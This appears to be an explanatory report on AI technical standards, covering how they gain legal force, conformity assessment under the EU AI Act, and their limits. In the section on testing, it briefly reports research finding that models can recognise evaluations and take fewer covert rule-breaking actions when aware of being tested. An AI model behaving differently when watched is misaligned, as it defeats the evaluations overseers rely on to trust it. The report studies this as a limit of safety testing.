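# Technical standards for AI: what they can and cannot guarantee under different legal and institutional systems

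## What is a technical standard, and how does it acquire legal force?

Technical standards for AI are documents that set out agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for AI systems, or for the organisations that build and run them. Committees of experts write them within standards bodies, organisations with a formal procedure for reaching consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce international standards, while CEN and CENELEC produce European ones. Governments rely on these standards because a law can require an AI system to be safe or fair without specifying what a developer must build, measure and document.

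Critics argue that technical standards cannot by themselves secure safety or value alignment, which means that an AI system's behaviour fits the values and norms it ought to respect. People disagree widely about whose values those are. On this view, how much a standard achieves depends on the law that refers to it, the bodies that check compliance and the remedies available to people who are harmed.

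### The definition

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 2004 vocabulary that was confirmed in August 2024, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Standardization and related activities*, and is still current. It defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best degree of order in a given context. The definition does not mention safety. According to a note to the definition, reproduced by the Croatian standards body HZN, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which is hard to do in a field as unsettled as AI.

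The definition also does not make a standard binding, so any legal force has to come from outside the document. World trade law explicitly distinguishes "technical regulations", which are mandatory, from "standards", which are not.

Some scholars use "standard" more widely, for any rule by which an expert body prescribes the quality of a practice or product, including rules from industry consortia and open-source communities. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use the narrow sense because the wide one covers too many different things to analyse together. The narrow sense suits this report better too, though the report also covers one US government framework that does much the same job as a standard.

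### Standards that firms want and standards that firms need a reason to follow

Railway gauge is a common example of a technical standard. Companies that lay track have reason to agree on a width, because tracks of different gauges don't form a usable line. Roberts and Ziosi call this an interconnectivity standard. Such standards need little outside encouragement, because a firm can sell its product to more people if it works with everyone else's. AI has seen little demand for them so far, since one company's language model mostly does not need to work with another's.

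Other standards deal with externalities, meaning harms that fall on someone other than the firm that causes them. In the textbook case of pollution, a factory has little motive to buy a filter because it pays for the filter while its neighbours get the cleaner air. Most of the work on safe and ethical AI falls into this category. Many of the same documents also help make different countries' rules compatible, which firms that sell across borders value. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards that address externalities typically need a push from regulation, reputation or commerce.

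The paper's 50 interviews with AI standards experts are consistent with this distinction. The experts said that companies had begun to use one international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but that this was an exception and adoption was generally low. Interviews are soft evidence, and the sample was chosen for variety of opinion rather than representativeness, but there is little other evidence because no public dataset records who has adopted which standard. Still, given the distinction, the success of standards for plugs and rail gauges is weak evidence that a firm will follow a standard that costs it money to protect strangers.

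### Standards for results and standards for procedures

Standards also differ in what they regulate. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, separates outcome-based standards, which set a level of performance a system must reach, from process-based standards, which specify the steps an organisation should take.

The first kind of standard can be very exact. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance. The European Commission wrote the specification itself, so it is not strictly a standard, but it shows the level of detail the Commission has in mind. A process-based standard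 might instead require a firm to carry out a human rights impact assessment, or to document where its data came from.

Schiff notes that outcome targets can be hard to audit and open to gaming, while procedures are easier to verify but can become box-ticking. A firm can also carry out every step a procedural standard requires and still release a harmful system, because the requirements cover only the steps. AI standards are largely procedural. Schiff finds that even the ISO/IEC reports on robustness testing and bias, which do address performance, often don't set precise numerical thresholds.

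The documents that matter most for AI are these:

- ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard: it covers how an organisation runs its AI work. A certificate under it describes the organisation and does not vouch for any particular model.
- The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and process-based.
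- The European standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, are to cover ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The first to appear was EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July 2026.

EN 18286 looks much like the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission requested it as a new standard built around compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. A firm can therefore be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still not meet the Act's requirements for such a system.

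### How a voluntary document gains force

The simplest route to legal force is direct reference, in which a legislature requires by statute that products of a certain type meet a named standard. Compliance, previously voluntary, becomes mandatory. Roberts and Ziosi describe the practice as widespread, since it lets regulators use expertise they would otherwise have to build themselves.

European law gives standards legal force in a subtler way, through a presumption of conformity. Since 1985, under the "New Approach", the EU has kept its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, which names the legal requirements to cover. CEN and CENELEC draft the text. The Commission then compares it with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's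 Official Journal. From that point, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to have met the law. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates that point to 14 October 2026 for EN 18286.

Publication in the Official Journal changes a harmonised standard's legal position. Before that, the standard is just a text that a committee has approved. The Substack writer adamleonsmith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies "can theoretically adopt standards that are gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Even after publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the published reference.

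The presumption is optional, so a provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way. It is also partial. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows a standard on logging therefore gains a presumption about record-keeping but not about accuracy. Authorities can also rebut the presumption, though the European Commission has sometimes described it loosely. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on these standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The FAQ is more exact, and explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, who must then show that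 the product does not comply.

In the same reply, the Commission calls standardisation a private, market-driven and consensus-based activity, and maintains that it has no power to interfere with the technical content so long as the text follows EU procedure and fits the legal requirements. Private parties therefore write the text, and a public body gives it legal effect. The AI Act's codes of practice, by contrast, confer no presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the standards were late.

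A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm followed a named standard or framework. An injured person can still sue if the rule protects the firm only against a regulator's fine, but loses a remedy that existed before if the rule also blocks private claims.

Buyers can give a standard force without legislation. A government department may accept tenders only from certified suppliers, and a large company may write a standard into its contracts. Roberts and Ziosi point to the "New Walmart Effect", in which a dominant buyer demands certificates and so changes how its suppliers behave. They doubt this will work as well for AI, because so many sectors use the same general-purpose models that no single buyer has comparable power. Contracts are also limited because normally only the parties can sue for breach. An employer who bought a faulty hiring tool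 may therefore have a claim under the contract, while the applicants the tool wrongly rejected have none.

Finally, courts can give weight to a standard that no statute or contract mentions. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful firms in the trade do. This evidence is usually not conclusive, so a judge may find a firm careless even though it followed the standard, perhaps because the firm knew of a danger the committee had overlooked.

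### Who says that a firm has met the standard?

All these routes need some way of establishing that the firm did what the document requires, which is called conformity assessment. In a self-assessment, the provider examines its own system and signs a declaration. In certification, an outside body examines the system and issues a written statement. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the certifiers and attests to their competence. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a European report on AI conformity assessment, lists several standards for this work, including ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies.

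The EU's AI Act mostly does not require outside checks for the systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight groups, and under Article 43, which covers conformity assessment, providers in seven of them assess their own systems. The exception is biometrics, where a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, an organisation, often private, that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments. A biometrics provider that has not fully applied the standards must use a notified body. The amendments of July 2026 changed Article 43, but their recitals still describe biometrics as the only Annex III group for which notified bodies are designated. AI inside products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in that law.

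Under the biometrics rule, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity and may also choose to have no outsider assess the system. This is odd, because one might expect an outsider to check whether the provider had followed the standard. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess systems in the other seven groups, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

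### From the document to the person

Suppose an AI system that ranks job applications gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, and one of those women loses a job over it. For a standard to have protected her, five things must hold:

1. The rule states the right thing. The standard has to identify this disparity as a fault and say how much of it is too much.
2. The test measures it. The provider has to run a test, on data that resemble the real applicants, that would reveal the disparity if it were there.
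3. Someone honest checks. A person with the skill and the access, and with no stake in a pass, has to confirm that the test took place and that the result is true.
4. Breach has consequences. A fine, an order to withdraw the product or the loss of a valuable contract has to make failure cost more than compliance.
5. The person harmed has a remedy. She has to be able to find out what happened, bring a complaint and get the decision reversed or receive compensation.

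The argument being tested is that a standard supplies at most the first two of these links. Drafters sometimes decline to supply even the first. Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024 that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Links three to five need an auditor, a regulator and a court or similar body, which a committee cannot create by publishing a document.

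Standards also exist for certifiers, and the Commission's ten areas include conformity assessment, but these standards still depend on an institution with the power to compel or punish. Somebody must check that auditors follow them. An accreditation body can do that, but it needs oversight too, and any standard written for it would again need someone to enforce it.

A better objection is that not every link in the chain is necessary. A conscientious firm may read a good standard, find the disparity and fix it, so that the applicant is treated fairly without an auditor, regulator or judge. This surely happens, and it is a large part of why standards are useful. But her protection then depends on the firm's goodwill, in the type of case where the firm's own interests give it the least reason to fix the disparity.

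The claim that standards alone cannot guarantee safety depends on what "alone" and "guarantee" mean. Taken literally, "guarantee" makes the claim trivial, since laws and courts do not guarantee safety either. If protection depended on five steps that each worked 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five would work only about 59% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a firm that expects lawsuits tests more carefully. "Guarantee" has to mean something weaker, such as protection that a person can count on even when the firm would prefer not to provide it.

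The word "alone" carries a similar risk, because few people propose standards with no institutions around them. Even the EU, which relies on standards more than most, backs them with authorities and penalties. The claim has real opponents only where someone treats compliance as sufficient, as when a company offers a certificate as proof that its system is safe, or a statute bars lawsuits by people harmed by a firm that followed the rules. The claim would be false if the same standard protected people about equally well under strong and weak regulators, and with or without access to a court, because the institutions would then be adding little.

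## What is the best case for relying on standards?

The case for relying on AI standards starts with the lack of alternatives. Firms in many countries build AI, but there is no world regulator, and a government that tightens its rules may fear losing the industry to a country that does not. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) concedes that such races to the bottom seldom happen, because policy and investment shift slowly, but he thinks the stakes in AI make it riskier to count on that slowness. He proposes using ISO, IEC and similar bodies, which already write international standards, rather than waiting for governments to create something new.

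Cihon expects standards to spread good practices from the firms that developed them to everyone else. He also expects them to build trust between laboratories that cannot observe each other's work, since a lab that publicly commits to a known standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its models. He thinks standards would also make AI cheaper to deploy. Some people worry that this could speed up a race in which developers neglect safety, but Cihon hopes that safety standards and the added trust would offset the effect.

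Cihon's evidence is that many firms have adopted standards voluntarily. In 2017 there were nearly 40,000 certificates, across 159 countries, for ISO/IEC 27001, a management-system standard for information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although the process could cost more than $100,000 per facility. So firms sometimes pay for a voluntary standard that mostly benefits other people. But these figures don't measure environmental results, and Cihon says that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

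Cihon divides standards much as Roberts and Ziosi later did, and calls those that protect outsiders "enforced standards", because they need an institution that rewards compliance or punishes cheating. He adds that the incentive to follow them is weaker when the work is less directly tied to an ordinary sale. Customers can demand a certificate with a finished product, but they don't buy experiments, so he thinks a standard for safe basic research is unlikely to appear unless AI researchers push for one.

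Cihon added another limit in a later comment on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, an essay by O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society). He wrote that standards have difficulty influencing the leading firms. Standards spread what the best firms already do and so raise the minimum for the rest. This works well for hiring tools, where a small vendor can copy a better vendor's bias tests, but poorly for the most advanced laboratories, which may be the first to meet a danger and then have no best practice to copy.

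### One file for every regulator

The newest version of the case is more technical. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI governance needs "ISO-like interoperability protocols, not just laws". They are worried about divergence. One country may class an AI system as low risk and another may class the same system as high risk, so a firm that sells in both has to assess and document it twice. Small firms feel this most. The paper compares four regimes and lists what a shared file could carry for each:

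| Jurisdiction | Approach | What the shared file would carry |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law with risk tiers, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale | Risk class, intended use, audit evidence, monitoring results |
| China | Registration of algorithms with the state, and security reviews | System identity, context of use, registry references, security controls |
| United States | Rules for particular sectors, and voluntary guidance such as the NIST framework | Risk-management profile, test results, internal controls |
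| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Non-binding regional guidance | Basic risk summary, transparency information |

The file, called a risk manifest, can be read by software and accompanies an AI system much as a nutrition label accompanies food. Wasi and colleagues give the invented example of a tool that helps recruiters sort résumés. Its manifest identifies the exact version of the tool and prohibits hiring decisions without human review. It also lists the training data and its under-representation of candidates with unconventional education, along with results from a test on 50,000 examples. For gender, the "equal opportunity difference" is 0.04 against a limit of 0.05, which means that the share of suitable candidates the tool selects differs by four percentage points between groups. For age, the tool selects the least favoured group at 0.82 times the rate of the most favoured one, against a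 minimum of 0.80. The manifest also specifies what the firm will monitor after release and includes a fallback that turns off automatic ranking.

This would be real progress for the job applicant in the earlier example, who missed out on a job because of a biased ranking tool. Officials in Brussels and Singapore could read the same number and compare it across vendors. But someone has to choose the limit of 0.05, and the proposal deliberately leaves limits and enforcement to each government. A regulator in a country with no limit would learn the size of the gap, but the manifest would give them no grounds to act on it.

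The figures also have to be true. A digital signature on the manifest shows that nobody has altered them since the firm signed, but Wasi and colleagues are clear that it can't show the firm tested on a fair sample. They want independent auditors to re-run the tests on the same data, and they warn that manifests without outside checks could become "compliance theater".

Their two main precedents are decent evidence that a legal duty works better when paired with a standard, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. They credit much of the success of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ISO/IEC 27001, which gave firms a working procedure for keeping data secure. They also point to the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program, which spread after a US executive order and government purchasing rules. Neither precedent shows a standard spreading without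 government backing, since the GDPR carried large fines and the US government, as a buyer, pushed for the software inventory.

### Expertise, trade rules and the price of a treaty

Standards lend legislators expertise, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that they are also easier to keep up to date, because engineers can revise a standard with less legal work than it takes to amend a statute, though standards bodies are slow too. The essay also lists benefits that standards bring even when no law uses them. A standard turns a vague in-house habit into steps that a new firm can copy. In the United States, rival labs that work together on safety also run less legal risk if they do it through standard-setting, which has special protection under antitrust law.

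O'Keefe and colleagues mainly argue that US law already takes many of its safety requirements from private standards and will probably continue to, not that this is the best way to regulate technology. They acknowledge that industry employees fill the committees, the public has little say, and a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read. The expertise also depends on who takes part. In 2019, according to Cihon, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into ISO and IEC's work on AI.

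World trade law gives international standards legal weight that the committees writing them cannot provide on their own. Article 2.4 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade, which is part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers cases where a member country needs a technical regulation. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the country must use it as a basis for the regulation, unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for the country's legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard and pursues a recognised aim such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

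The rule has worked at least once, in 2002, when Peru won a dispute over a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, contrary to an international food standard. It is much less certain how far the rule would work for AI. Cihon notes that the agreement covers products and the processes tied to them, which leaves out basic research. Scholars disagree about whether it covers software with no physical form, which may instead fall under the WTO's separate rules on services. The agreement also lets countries depart from a standard when urgent problems of safety or national security arise, and it does not require them to regulate at all.

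Formal disputes are rare as well. Cihon cites a 2015 WTO publication that counts about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and 6 disputes. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* (2024) suggests that the WTO committee in charge may have to widen its scope to deal with AI. Trade law also might not spread safety, because Article 2.4 pulls national rules towards the international standard whether that standard is strong or weak. A country that wants stricter AI rules than a weak standard contains could have to defend them.

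Companies can also help spread standards abroad. Cihon's example is DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals so that its foreign competitors would face the restrictions that American regulation already imposed on it. An AI firm bound by a standard in one large market might do the same, although in DuPont's case the domestic law came first.

Wasi and colleagues argue that treaties stall because states guard their sovereignty and now treat AI as a strategic asset, whereas a firm will adopt a common manifest because one file is cheaper than four. They expect large government buyers to demand manifests within one to two years and the big cloud providers to settle on a single format in about three, and they think ISO and IEC might ratify it in four to five. This would plausibly cost less than a treaty, but the paper doesn't estimate either cost. Its own comparisons suggest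 a longer wait, since the GDPR took six years from proposal to enforcement and ISO/IEC 27001 took roughly a decade to become common in large firms.

### Does anyone think standards are enough?

The main advocates of standards do not claim that standards are sufficient. Cihon writes that standards "will not achieve all AI policy goals", and Wasi and colleagues call laws "indispensable". O'Keefe and colleagues want standards that do not let a firm infer that its system is safe merely because it has met a list of requirements. These advocates disagree with critics mostly about emphasis and about what to do first.

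Governments mostly come to rely on standards alone without anyone arguing for it. Brookings (2024) found that the United States, China and the EU had all named standards as critical to their AI strategies. A legislature can then pass a general law and leave the difficult decisions to a standards committee. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems without giving a number. If the committee also declines to give one, as European drafters were inclined to do on fundamental rights, then nobody has decided how much error is too much, even though the statute and the standard both appear to address it.

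A legislature may also never pass an AI law. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, so for many firms the voluntary NIST framework is the most detailed official account of careful development. Older laws on discrimination and negligence still apply, but they were not written for AI, and a firm that follows the framework can fairly say it has done what the government recommended. As a result, the country has come to rely mostly on the framework, without anyone having to claim that it was sufficient.

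Support for standards in general can also hide disagreement about what they should contain. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people seem to agree that standards matter for the safety of the most advanced AI, but often don't make clear what kind they mean.

### Containers, internet protocols and the UL mark

Wasi and colleagues compare their manifest to a shipping container, whose standard dimensions hardly needed enforcing. In the 1950s, American shipping lines each chose the container size that suited them. Sea-Land used 35-foot containers and Matson used 24-foot ones, so equipment built for one line's containers did not suit the other's. ISO agreed on common dimensions in the 1960s. Sea-Land and Matson had invested heavily in their own sizes and held out for years, but most of the industry moved to 20 and 40 feet because a standard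 container could travel on anyone's ship, train or lorry.

Commercial need drove nearly all of the standardization of shipping containers, but it did not ensure that they were safe. A weak container fits the crane as well as a strong one, and dock workers are the ones who get crushed if it fails. Governments dealt with safety through a treaty, the International Convention for Safe Containers of 1972, which requires official approval of containers and regular examination afterwards. AI manifests will probably have the same problem, because firms that sell abroad have a strong reason to want a common format but much less reason to report unflattering numbers in it.

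TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries internet traffic, spread for much the same reason: a computer that doesn't use it cannot reach the others. Official endorsement mattered less than a working network. ISO promoted a rival set of protocols, and from 1990 the US government told federal agencies to buy products that supported it. TCP/IP still won, because American public money had helped give it a head start and too many people were already using it by then.

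One reader of O'Keefe and colleagues' essay, who works in the field, offered HTTP, the protocol for web pages, as proof that standards bodies can solve hard coordination problems. Another replied that the design of the web's protocols had led to countless security flaws. Both have a point. BCP 38, an internet standards document from 2000, recommends that network operators block outgoing traffic with a forged return address, which attackers use to flood their victims with data. Filtering is a burden on the operator and mainly protects other people's networks, and many operators still don't do it. The standards body that produced BCP 38 also looks after TCP/IP, so the difference in uptake between the two has more to do with who benefits than with who wrote them.

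Electrical safety is a better precedent for AI, because electrical products often harmed people who had no part in making them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers backed an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to test electrical equipment. The insurers had to pay when an insured building burned down, whoever was at fault, so they gained from safer wiring. The National Electrical Code followed in 1897. Cities and states wrote it into law, and local inspectors could refuse an installation that used unapproved equipment. After a product passes, UL also sends inspectors to the factory to check that the goods it makes still match the sample UL tested. A manufacturer could do without the UL mark, but it would have trouble with insurers, inspectors and shops.

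Cihon thinks that standards can lower insurance premiums for AI firms too, and protect them in lawsuits. The history of UL makes the insurance benefit look more promising than it is. Unlike a homeowner with fire insurance, a job applicant rejected because of biased ranking has no policy that covers her loss. The firm's liability insurer pays only if she can sue the firm and win. The insurer's interest in a fair hiring tool is therefore about as strong as her legal right to sue, and a safe harbour that blocked her claim would weaken that interest. Fire insurers could also learn from a long run of similar losses, but insurers of AI firms do not yet have such a record, least of all for catastrophes.

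The parallel is closer where an AI system damages property or injures someone in a car, since the victims often have insurance and their insurers will want fewer claims. For hiring, lending and most other decisions about people, hardly anyone is in the insurers' position. There is also little equivalent to the building inspector. A city can refuse to let a builder connect a badly wired house to the grid, but in most places an employer can start using a ranking tool without anyone's approval.

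## Can a standard specify and test for safe behaviour?

A building inspector has a code that defines safe wiring and a meter that shows whether a circuit complies. An inspector of AI systems would similarly need a written description of safe behaviour and a test that shows which systems fit it. Critics doubt that a committee can provide either for the most capable systems. Some also doubt that it makes sense to call a model safe before anyone knows how people will use it.

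### Gaps in the instructions

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. Nearly every contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing down even the foreseeable cases would cost more than it was worth. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argued that AI developers have the same problem. Developers often train a system with a reward, a score the system learns to maximise, and this score leaves things out just as a contract does.

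Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. Her contract has no clause about vases, but she walks round it because she knows her employer would want her to and because a court would expect her to take reasonable care. Now suppose a robot does the job and earns one point per box. It can move 60 boxes an hour by going straight through the vase, or 55 by going round, so it scores higher by breaking the vase. If the vase is worth as much to the company as moving 100 boxes, the hour's work is worth minus 40 boxes to the company by the straight route and 55 by the detour. The developer can add a penalty for broken vases, but that penalty won't cover the next obstacle, which may be a wet floor or a child.

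A worker can manage with an incomplete contract because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build AI that can draw on courts and norms the way people do.

A standard has gaps because the committee that writes it can only list the faults it knows about. A standard for hiring tools, for example, can't list a fault that a new type of model will introduce next year. If the law treats the list as a firm's whole duty, nobody is responsible for the new fault. If a judge can still ask whether the firm took reasonable care, the firm can be held responsible, though only after the harm has happened. This difference supports the view that standards need institutions such as courts to deal with the faults they miss.

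An incomplete standard can still be useful. The electrical code has gaps too, and buildings are much safer for having it. But wiring can fail in a fairly limited number of ways, and the people who wrote the code had many past fires to learn from. An AI tool that only ranks job applications is closer to wiring than a general-purpose model that can both draft contracts and operate a computer.

A standard can also require providers to look for hazards that its drafters missed. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) sets out a scheme in which a provider must declare what its system is for, consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and link every hazard it finds to a control and every control to a test. Someone still has to judge whether the provider looked hard enough, and a general clause about foreseeable misuse can't settle that in advance.

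The robot example is somewhat out of date. Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a current one will readily recommend walking round the vase. But it may not act on that norm every time, and it may apply the right norm to the wrong facts if it has misinterpreted its situation. The problem has therefore moved partly from specifying safe behaviour to finding a way to test how often the model gets it wrong.

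### What a passed test shows

A standard test is only useful if different laboratories can run it and get similar results. This is harder with AI than with wiring, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing the random numbers and software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that the test may then no longer resemble real use, where loads vary and developers update the model. They suggest counting a result as reproducible if the measured property stays within a stated range when conditions change, and having laboratories report how much it varied. This seems a workable way to make tests repeatable, though a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing.

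In *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, Pouget (2023) thought that nobody knew how to write adequate tests for neural networks, the type of system behind most recent progress in AI. Neural networks learn from data in ways their developers don't expect. One may learn to recognise the background of a photograph instead of the object, and still do well in tests where the same objects appear against the same backgrounds. Some networks relied on pixel patterns that people can't see, which researchers discovered only when someone thought to check. Pouget worried that a standard built on such tests would create false confidence.

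He accepted that imperfect tests could be enough for narrow, low-risk uses, and that rules on monitoring and record-keeping would help eliminate bad systems. Developers have also done far more testing since 2023. But Bisconti and Galisai, who defend standards, still describe evaluation as immature. They write that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

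Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so passing all *n* tests gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a laboratory would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. These figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of real use, so they do not hold when an attacker searches for a prompt that makes the system fail.

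The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as it does in use, but there is now some evidence against this. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This shows only that models can spot a test when asked. Later that year Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether spotting a test changes how models behave. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it didn't. A good score may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

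Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose collecting evidence after release. A standard can require the provider to release the system to a few users first and then to more, while monitoring for early signs of trouble. Real use produces better evidence than any laboratory can, but the first users bear the risk of faults that the laboratory missed.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

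Some engineers think that even better tests of a model couldn't establish safety. Dobbe (2025) argues this in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. That report deals mainly with technical ways to reduce risk and defines a safe AI system as one that avoids harmful outputs. Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. Engineers in this tradition think safety depends on how all the parts of a system work together, including operators, managers and work instructions as well as software.

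Dobbe takes the distinction between reliability and safety from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A laboratory can measure a model's reliability by testing the model alone, but reliability is not enough for safety and not always necessary. If a government uses a facial recognition system to persecute a minority, near-perfect accuracy makes the system more dangerous. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying with them is safe because crews get new measurements during the flight and pilots train for sudden changes.

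The harm the hiring tool does also depends on how recruiters use it. If they read every application anyway and used the ranking only to decide the order, a known bias might do little harm. But they could do a lot of harm by using the tool to reject people for a type of job on which nobody had tested it, even if it had passed every bias test.

Dobbe thinks general-purpose models make this worse because of what system safety engineers call the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits like those steel places on a bridge, so developers keep adding functions, and then more layers of software to fix the problems those functions cause, until nobody understands what the whole system should do. When a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the people who wrote the software are also further from the people who know how it will be used. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe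 would prefer a simpler system built for the purpose. He thinks product safety standards will never be sufficient because they concentrate on technical measures, although large technology companies would benefit from a single standard that let them certify a general-purpose system for everyone.

Dobbe wrote this brief within about a week of the report it responds to, and he argues from engineering experience and examples, without data on AI accidents. He seems right that certifying a model can't guarantee that every use of it is safe. His further claim that models "cannot be safe in isolation" is harder to accept in full. In nearly any setting, a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is safer than one that explains it, and a developer who fixes this once protects the users of thousands of products built on that model.

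His argument doesn't rule out standards for whole systems either. Since 1969, the US military has had a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, that sets out how contractors should find and control hazards across an entire system. Bisconti and Galisai propose something similar for AI, in two layers. General standards would supply the methods, and separate profiles for medicine, transport or banking would supply the thresholds, since a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They warn that the two layers could leave gaps if the authority for medicine and the authority for AI each assumed that the other was responsible. General-purpose models also have uses that no profile covers, and these would have methods but no threshold.

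### Slow committees and fast models

Even where a committee could write a good test, it might finish too late. Roberts and Ziosi studied this problem through a single case, standards meant to make large language models fairer. They interviewed 50 people who write standards, adopt them in government and business, or work at institutions that compete with the traditional standards bodies. The interviewees generally thought international standards could help and spoke well of the reputation and procedures of the bodies that write them, but they also described four problems.

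One problem was low adoption. Interviewees blamed weak incentives for firms and the number of overlapping documents from industry groups and government institutes, which left companies unsure which to follow. Certification is also difficult because developers change their language models constantly, so a model's certificate might become outdated soon after it was issued. Some interviewees therefore preferred to certify organisations instead.

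Another problem was that standards committees have to settle disagreements on technical grounds, which works better for setting the size of a plug than for defining fairness. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not address fairness directly. The third problem was that small firms, civil society groups and people from poorer countries often lack the time or money to take part.

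The last of the four was speed. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A three-year standard started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have been finished in late 2025, several generations of models later. ISO and IEC published a specification on treating unwanted bias in 2024, but it isn't specific to language models, and Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to them. Older methods for treating bias mostly concern systems that sort people into groups, where a tester can count, for example, who got an interview, but it's much less clear what to count when the output is text.

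The obvious remedies conflict. The faster procedures at ISO and IEC allow less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to steer the result. Wider participation strengthens the text's claim to represent the public, but some interviewees said it had slowed the work because newcomers joined late and reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi argue against replacing the traditional standards bodies with quicker ones, as happened with internet protocols. Safety standards need more outside pressure behind them than protocols did, and the traditional bodies already have the ties to governments and certifiers that could supply it. They also oppose making ISO as fast as a consortium, because that could weaken the consensus that gives its documents their standing. They recommend that the traditional bodies standardise well-established, "trailing-edge" issues, mostly through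 standards for processes and management, and leave "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models, to partners that can revise their documents quickly. Those partners would include MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up.

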